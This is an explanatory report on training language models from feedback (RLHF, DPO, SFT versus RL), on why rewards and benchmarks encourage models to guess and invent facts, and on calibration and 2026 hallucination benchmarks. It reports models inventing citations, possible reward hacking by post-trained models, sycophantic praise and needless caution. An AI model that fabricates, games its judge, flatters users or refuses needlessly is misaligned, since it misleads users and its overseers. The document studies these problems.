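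When a program checks answers in mathematics or code, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer passes and 0 if it doesn't, as in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025). *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train models that reason at length. A confident tone can't make a wrong answer pass the check, but the method is useful only where the correct answer is known or a test exists.

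A pass-or-fail reward also gives every failure the same score. If the right answer in the misconception example scores 1 and the other two score 0, the shares with β = 0.5 become 76% for the right answer, 17% for the misconception and 7% for "I don't know". The misconception is still two and a half times as common as "I don't know", as it was in human text. To change that ratio, developers have to score a wrong answer lower than "I don't know".

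### Why reinforcement learning helps at all

RLHF and DPO can learn from the same comparisons, so it isn't obvious why RLHF's two stages should give better results. Swamy and colleagues call the advantage odd because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Its scores for the language model's new answers are predictions that add no new human judgments.

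*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same model under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions. Training must also find the exact optimum. RLHF fits a reward model to the data by minimising a forward KL divergence, then trains the language model against it by minimising a reverse one. DPO trains the language model directly on the data. "Likelihood" in the title mainly refers to the likelihood of people's choices between answers, so the proof doesn't show that training on comparisons is equivalent to training on demonstrations. A method that fits comparisons directly already penalises bad answers, so it is unclear what RLHF's separate reward model and new samples add.

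To test whether online training has a real advantage, Swamy and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both methods, so that the algorithm couldn't account for any difference. The offline version trained directly on human comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the best and worst according to the reward model became a new pair for DPO. The online version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. In one set of runs its advantage was 10 to 12 percentage points, and this stayed about the same when they used less of the data. A round of online training also improved models that had already been through offline DPO, with no new human judgements.

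The experiments count against several possible explanations for the improvement from online training. Both versions had the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a better penalty can't be the whole reason. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made the optimum easier to find. Online training still gave an improvement when all the comparisons came from a single model, which counts against the idea that reward models benefit more from varied data. Separate reward models judged unfamiliar summaries better than the implicit reward in DPO, but they also judged familiar kinds of summary better, and that also needs explaining.

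Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. A separate reward model only has to score a finished summary. DPO's implicit reward consists of the probabilities of individual tokens, and each must account for everything that might follow, so learning it is as hard as learning to write. Training a reward model first finds a simple rule that fits people's choices, and reinforcement learning then considers only language models that do well by that rule. This narrows the search without adding information. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as ones of the same size.

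They also tested two cases in which judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. In the other, the score measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with one human summary. A judge would have to know that human summary, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this case.

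These results fit the explanation, but two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement of any kind. The test with shared words is stronger evidence because a second round of offline training raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit. All the experiments concern summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4o did most of the judging. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

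The puzzle about where the extra information comes from also applies only when the reward model learns once from a fixed set of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues could collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model, and a program that checks mathematics provides new information about every answer it marks.

Even then, reinforcement learning may add little if the demonstrations are good enough. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 artificial problems about diagnosing failures in the training of language models, with a program to mark the answers. On the harder problems, supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised a model's score from 0.31 to 0.79. In a pilot, 15 steps of reinforcement learning from the base model had no visible effect. In the main test,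 60 steps improved on supervised fine-tuning by 0.22 points, which could have been chance, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Most of the errors left after supervised fine-tuning were the same in every sample. The algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same problem, so if they all contain the same mistake, there is no better answer to reinforce.

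## What the first experiments found

The best-known early evidence for training on feedback comes from two OpenAI studies, one on summarizing and one on following instructions in general. In both, people clearly preferred the answers of models trained on feedback to those of models trained only to imitate. But both studies put imitation at a disadvantage, and later comparisons suggest that this matters.

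### Summaries of Reddit posts

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained models on people's comparisons of summaries. The models mostly copied sentences from the text. The labellers, the people paid to judge the summaries, thought they were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

Stiennon and colleagues put a lot of work into how people judged the summaries. They trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did worst. Each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean before reading the original post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

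On one set of pairs, all written by the smaller supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across all the training data, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement from 72% to 77%, but the team usually paid for only one judgement per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

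The demonstrations were Reddit users' own summaries of 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. In the main test, labellers chose between a model's summary and the user's own. They preferred the summary from a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times larger won 43% of the time. A model that imitated Reddit users perfectly, producing each summary as often as they do, would win 50% of the time, so the small feedback model did better than perfect imitation would.

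The feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters did even better. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and this model wrote longer ones, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

Labellers gave 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries the top score of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model's and 23% for the users' own. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered. In one example, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a cycle ride to the beach with a girl. The feedback model's summary mentions that it is his first date and that they are cycling, both of which the supervised model's summary leaves out.

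Stiennon and colleagues tested whether some of the improvement came from optimising any reasonable score, whether or not it reflected people's judgements. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from a supervised model and kept the one that scored highest, using either their reward models or ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries less, and they started to get worse sooner as the number of samples grew. ROUGE rewards resemblance to human text, as the prediction loss does, so this is good evidence that the choice of score mattered.

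The reward models had faults too. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training too hard against an early reward model also made summaries worse.

### From Reddit to the news

Stiennon and colleagues then had the models summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The models trained on Reddit posts had no further training for this. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7:

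| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 6.7 billion parameters, with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, supervised on news, 11 billion | 316 | 5.92 |

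The supervised Reddit model did slightly worse on news than a base model given only some examples in its prompt. The feedback model performed nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. Learning what people value in a summary seems to have carried over to news better than learning how Reddit users write one.

Coming close to the highlights is a modest achievement, because the same labellers gave higher marks to the first three sentences of each article, copied unchanged, than to the highlights.

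### The missing comparison

The feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labellers, whereas the supervised models had to learn from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. For a fair test, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to pay the labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, then train a supervised model on those. They acknowledge this and say it would have been too expensive.

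We can't tell how much of the improvement came from using comparisons and how much from using careful people. The result does show that feedback works better than imitating a large collection of mediocre examples, which was the usual alternative at the time. Feedback also took a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

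### Following instructions

InstructGPT partly addresses this objection, because Ouyang and colleagues paid people to write the demonstrations as well as to judge answers. They followed the usual order, training first on the demonstrations, then building a reward model, then using reinforcement learning. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt to train the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 more prompts from customers.

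The labellers were contractors from Upwork and Scale AI who had done well on a screening test, which included spotting offensive or otherwise sensitive text. Nineteen of the roughly 40 answered a survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their instructions put helpfulness to the user first when they were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the model was tested against a slightly different standard from the one it was trained on.

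The result that drew most attention was that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions.

In the most important comparison here, labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to the supervised model of 175 billion parameters, which had trained on the demonstrations alone. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of a few individuals.

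Even this comparison is biased towards feedback. InstructGPT's training used rankings as well as demonstrations, so more human work went into it than into the supervised model. The training prompts also differed. Customers wrote only 1,430 of the 12,725 demonstration prompts, and contractors wrote the rest. Customers wrote 26,584 of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The test also used customers' prompts, though from different customers, so InstructGPT had been trained much more than the supervised model on the kind of request in the test.

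### Truth, toxicity and other tests

Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models made things up, because preference ratings don't directly measure whether an answer is true. They used closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a given text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the prompt in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

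The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, while its results section calls the improvements "small but significant". Both descriptions could be fair, because GPT-3's largest version scored 18% in the original study, and doubling that would still leave most questions without a true and informative answer. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the InstructGPT models tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state something false with confidence.

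In the toxicity test, the models continued the openings of sentences, some of which were already offensive. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. This suggests that the training mainly made the model better at following instructions. The supervised model was the least toxic, but its continuations fitted the text worst and were the least popular, possibly because they were very short.

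InstructGPT showed no improvement on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. These tests compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, and an unbiased model would give both sentences in a pair the same probability. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful made its preferences stronger. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias, since the preferences seemed to strengthen whether or not they matched a stereotype.

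Mixing in pretraining text only partly made up for the losses that feedback training caused on other tests. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but still trailed it on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP) and on translation from French. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

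InstructGPT also made mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but that some experts believed the sock helped the brain come out of its altered state. It also wrote that nobody could accurately predict what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. The researchers thought the model accepted false premises, as in the sock example, because few training prompts contained them. They attributed its excessive caution about the pumpkin partly to their instructions to labellers to reward humility.

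### Later comparisons of demonstrations and feedback

More recent studies mostly use a program to check answers instead of asking people which they prefer. They therefore measure whether a model gets the right answer, and often whether it still does when the task changes, which is narrower than what the OpenAI studies measured.

The most influential paper is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Its title gives its conclusion about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers first used some SFT on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts both text and images. They then trained the resulting model further with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

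One task was a card game in which the model has to combine four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was finding a route through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always explained the rule in force. In two further tests the rules stayed the same but the images changed, to red cards instead of black ones or to cities other than New York. The scores on the changed tasks, in per cent, were:

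| Changed task | Starting model | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Routes as text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Routes as images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Routes as images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

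Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at every changed task, and reinforcement learning made it better. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on individual steps along the route fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, a drop so large that the model had probably stopped using the rule in the prompt.

The improvement from reinforcement learning varied a lot, however. On the card game with new values, it was only 3 or 4 percentage points. The improvement also depended on letting the model try again after the checking program commented on its answer. With the same amount of computation, the improvement on the text version was 6 points when the program could check up to ten attempts, but about half a point when it checked only one.

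Reinforcement learning also needed the right starting point. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling text and the program couldn't extract an answer to score. It also failed when they started from a model that had been given too much supervised fine-tuning and kept applying the old rule.

Several replies attribute the poor results of supervised fine-tuning to the demonstrations. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the demonstrations in the card and route experiments contained no long passages of reasoning, and that the supervised model in another well-known comparison was trained only briefly. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can match or outperform reinforcement learning on changed tasks if the data are suitable.

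The amount of data matters too, because a model writes many answers during reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the amounts comparable, using models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 series. Supervised fine-tuning carried over to other tasks much better when it had as many correct answers to learn from as reinforcement learning did. The two methods did equally well when they had the same total number of sampled answers. Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when the demonstrations were also a careful mixture from different sources rather than all from one larger model.

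This is close to the equal-effort comparison that was missing in 2020, although it covers reasoning problems with checkable answers rather than summaries that people have to judge. It also doesn't fully separate imitation from feedback, because selecting correct answers to use as demonstrations already puts some feedback into the data.

Other researchers accept that supervised fine-tuning usually does worse than reinforcement learning on changed tasks, and try to improve it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the training examples, which narrows the gap for models that handle images. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) changes the loss so that examples count for less when the model gives them a low probability. This reduces how strongly the model is trained to copy careless demonstrations, without any outside judgement of its answers, but presumably the model also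 learns less from good answers that it gives a low probability.

Feedback can also produce the demonstrations. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model receives a written comment on its answer and produces several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best follows the comment, and the model then trains on it as a demonstration. This works only if the model can use comments. On a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the smallest version 1%.

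Reinforcement learning may still be better than supervised fine-tuning at preserving a model's existing abilities. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reviews research which found that reinforcement learning leaves a model closer to its starting point and causes less forgetting. But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* warns that many comparisons measure only how much a model retains, and a model can keep more of its old abilities without having learned the new task any better.

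## Invented facts after feedback training

Post-training is partly meant to stop models inventing facts, but they still do it. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three made something up. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Some kinds of post-training may make the problem worse, including training on demonstrations that contain only true statements.

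### How true demonstrations can teach invention

Suppose a contractor looks up a composer's date of birth and writes it into a demonstration. If the model learned the date in pretraining, the demonstration trains it to state what it learned. If it didn't, its parameters contain no basis for choosing that date over another, and the demonstration trains it to answer other questions with a date even when it hasn't learned the correct one.

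John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. He also described the opposite mistake, in which a contractor writes "I don't know" to a question the model could answer. This trains the model to give that response even when it has learned the answer. The right demonstration therefore depends on what a particular model has learned, which the contractor can't see. A set of answers that suits a large model may teach a small one to make things up, whether people or a larger model wrote them.

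Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked a model from Google's PaLM 2 family a large set of short factual questions, repeating each question many times with different examples in the prompt. They then sorted the facts by whether the model gave them reliably, sometimes, or never. Finally, they fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of questions and correct answers, each with a different share of facts the original model never gave.

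The copies learned the unknown facts more slowly than the familiar ones. The unknown facts did little harm while a copy had learned few of them, but as it learned more, its wrong answers to other questions increased roughly in proportion. A copy trained only on unknown facts got about 38% of the test questions right at its best point and about 26% by the end of training. A copy trained on facts that the original model sometimes got right scored about 44% at its best point and 43% at the end. Kalai and colleagues cite this work as showing that fine-tuning on new information can reduce invented facts at first and increase them later.

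The experiment covers one model and one kind of question, and the model had to answer every time, so it measures wrong answers rather than a choice to guess. Stopping the training early also avoided most of the damage. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the decline from long training disappeared. So demonstrations can teach a model to decline to answer, but only if someone first tests which questions that model can answer, which is already a form of feedback.

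### Making "I don't know" pay

Feedback scores the model's own answers, so the score depends on what the model knows. Reward can't teach a model the birthday of someone it has never read about, but it can teach the model to answer when its internal signs of confidence are strong and to decline when they are weak. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that such signs exist. A model's internal activity, and its replies to questions about its own answers, helped to predict whether the answers were right.

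Whether reward teaches a model to guess depends on how it treats wrong answers. Suppose a right answer gets 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", gets 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right then averages 0.3 points by guessing, and even a guess with a 1% chance is worth making. Programs that mark mathematics or code usually score answers this way, so the problem can arise in training as well as in testing.

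Now suppose that each wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right earns

p − (1 − p)L

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence t, one sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the guess with a 30% chance earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. (The 2025 preprint of the argument prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't fit the formula.) The average scores for several levels of confidence are:

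| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Declining earns 0 in every column. Giving t points for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same effect, since it only shifts and rescales the scores.

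The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination compared two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, its set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one scores −4.

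### What benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues claim that benchmarks reward guessing. To support this, they surveyed ten popular benchmarks in their 2025 preprint and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale.

Benchmarks that favour guessing matter even if developers don't train on them, because developers use the scores to choose between training data, designs and algorithms. A change that makes a model decline to answer more often, and slightly lowers its accuracy, looks like it made the model worse. Kalai and colleagues think that adding another test for invented facts wouldn't help much as long as the main benchmarks still favour guessing.

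The survey shows that developers have this incentive, but not how much it causes models to invent facts. Developers can also resist it. For example, OpenAI publishes a ranking for its own models that puts correct answers first, no answer second and wrong answers last, but doesn't quantify the differences.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing benchmarks so that each question includes its scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. For example, the rule might be that a right answer earns full credit, declining to answer earns 75% credit and a wrong answer earns nothing. Without such a rule, the question doesn't indicate whether a wild guess is welcome. No fixed penalty suits both a student helped by a rough answer and an engineer checking the load limit of a lift, because they would want different confidence thresholds for answering.

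Kalai and colleagues tested how the change would affect a developer's choices, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. With no penalty, declining is pointless, so the model instead used its second attempt to pick the better of two answers.

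The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by declining every question. Explaining the rule evidently isn't enough for a model that overestimates its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues didn't train any model on open rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how far training would correct this.

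### Calibration before and after feedback

A model can follow a threshold only if its confidence is roughly accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that feedback training can make a model's confidence less accurate. OpenAI grouped the model's answers to a set of multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gave them, then compared each group's average probability with the share of its answers that were right. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after reinforcement learning.

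Rewarding right answers should make a model's probabilities less accurate. Suppose that, on many similar questions, a model gives one option 70% and three others 10% each, and that these probabilities are accurate. If it picks options in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1). If it always picks the most likely option, it is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes that option's probability towards 100%, although the option is still right only 70% of the time, so the probability no longer shows how likely the answer is to be right. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for more than right answers to multiple-choice questions, so this may not fully explain GPT-4's result.

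A loss of calibration isn't always a fault. A model can get below the singleton bound only by departing from its training text, and Kalai and colleagues say that well-behaved models should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Users need a different kind of calibration, in which the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right.

It is possible to reward this directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and also state a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus (1 − q)² if the answer is right or q² if it is wrong. With a true chance p of being right, the average reward is

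p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when q equals p. A model with a 30% chance of being right gets an expected reward of 0.09 if it states 30% confidence, and −0.27 if it states 90%.

At the best value of q, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model still benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties for misplaced confidence would remove this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, the same guess would earn about −0.31 even with honest confidence, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

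Damani and colleagues tested their method on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. They report a calibration error of 0.37 after training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 after training with their own reward. Accuracy was about the same. Feedback training therefore doesn't have to harm calibration, at least where a program can check the answers. The method is harder to use for open-ended writing, where one reply can contain dozens of claims.

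### When the judge can't check

People who compare two answers rarely look up every reference in them, so a reward model may learn to favour answers that merely look well sourced. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, using 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medicine. Some questions asked for well-known works, some asked for obscure ones, and the rest had no correct reference.

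The rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in post-trained ones. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. This difference was 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more models. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, so the extra length doesn't explain the result.

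These figures don't show that post-training removed knowledge. A base model often doesn't follow a request for sources, so it has fewer chances to write false citations. Naboulsi accepts that the results could be explained simply by trained models following the request more often. Naboulsi also registered a prediction in advance that, if reward had taught the models to fabricate, the increase would be larger where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't.

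Naboulsi also trained a small preference model on surface features of the citations, with no information about whether the works existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This shows what a judge that didn't check whether the works existed would reward, but not that developers used such a judge. Naboulsi didn't train the same model with different rewards, which would be needed to settle the cause. The fabrication rates are also uncertain, because another language model checked the citations, and it tended to count real works as fake when its web searches worked badly.

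### Measurements from 2026

HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, tests models in conversation. Researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and two German institutes wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model added two follow-up questions to each. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, a claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but still hallucinated in about 30% of cases.

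On the research questions, with web search, 7% of Opus 4.5's references failed the check for existence, while the error rate for content was 29.5%. A user who clicks on a link and finds a real paper therefore hasn't ruled out errors in content, which are more common.

AA-Omniscience measures what models can recall and how they behave when they can't. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has three main measures:

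- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **The hallucination rate** covers only the questions that the model doesn't get right. It is the share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none.
- **The net score** rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

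The hallucination rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not as a share of all the answers it gave. When the benchmark appeared, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Out of every 100 questions, each model failed to answer 61 correctly. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39 of those, and GPT-5 to about 49.

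A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that ranked far from the top for accuracy.

Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, these were the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page:

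| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy (best setting of each model) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | not given |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The net score's definition suggests that it is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 questions in 100 right and about 22 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and about 5 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 36 or so. Fable would lead by about 9 points if only right answers counted. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer puts Carbon 8 points ahead, and subtracting three would widen its lead to about 43.

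### Fifty findings, tested again

Many well-known findings about invented facts come from models that few people still use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models, published between late 2022 and late 2025, on 20 models released from July 2024 to September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date and used it to estimate the effect at the end of September 2026. They called a claim expired if this estimate was a fifth or less of the original effect.

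By this definition, 22 of the 50 claims had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger. Most of the expired claims were about failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or missing a fact in the middle of a long text. The three that had become stronger were that models prefer their own writing when they act as judges, give praise that follows the user's preferences, and produce poor random numbers.

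The claim that language models fabricate citations was among those that had expired. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely cited a work that didn't exist, though some other models still did. Models still invented facts in specialised fields and names of software packages, but less than before.

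*Nature* reported the results in November 2026. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises that report, notes that the analysis had not been peer reviewed. The method is also limited because a claim can expire according to the trend line while the effect remains strong in a particular model, and because developers are most likely to have noticed and fixed the widely cited failures.

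*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the rate of accurate references varied about tenfold between models. For every developer with models of several sizes, the smallest model did worst. The study also gave the models 50 passages linked to fake references that were already in the published literature. The models rarely reproduced those references. When they fabricated a reference, it was usually new, which suggests that they were inventing references rather than repeating other people's.

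Fake references in published papers have become more common. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. Among 2.47 million biomedical papers, it found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) also covered preprints and estimated that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Both audits report a sharp rise, though their counts differ greatly.

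This is consistent with the retest. Papers take months to appear, and Topaz pointed out that many more people now use language models, including older models. The total number of invented references can therefore rise even as the rate per answer falls.

### Feedback, web search and larger models

HalluHard provides the clearest evidence on web search because it tested the same models with and without search. Search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to about 30%, and that of GPT-5.2 Thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. On the research questions, Opus 4.5's errors about whether a source exists fell by about four fifths, from 38.6% to 7%, while its errors about what the source contains fell by about two thirds, from 83.9%. Search gives a model facts it never learned, but the model still has to read them correctly and keep to them.

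Size also seems to help. Without search, the hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5. Among Claude models, it was 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. The Decoder also reports that reasoning before answering reduced errors, but that more reasoning didn't always help, since longer answers contained more claims that could be wrong. These comparisons are harder to interpret than the one for search, because a developer's small and large models may also differ in their post-training. Newer models may also have seen more of the facts in question, because their training text extends later.

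AA-Omniscience results can roughly show whether a model makes fewer errors because it knows more or because it declines more often. The best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in early September 2026, before the questions changed. Grok 4, which Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked first for accuracy at the launch, gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1, which led on accuracy in September, had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies about 24 wrong answers per 100. It made fewer errors because it knew more, and it was no readier to decline. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining about 73% of the time, compared with 64% for Grok 4. The questions it failed to answer correctly were probably harder than the ones Grok 4 had missed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

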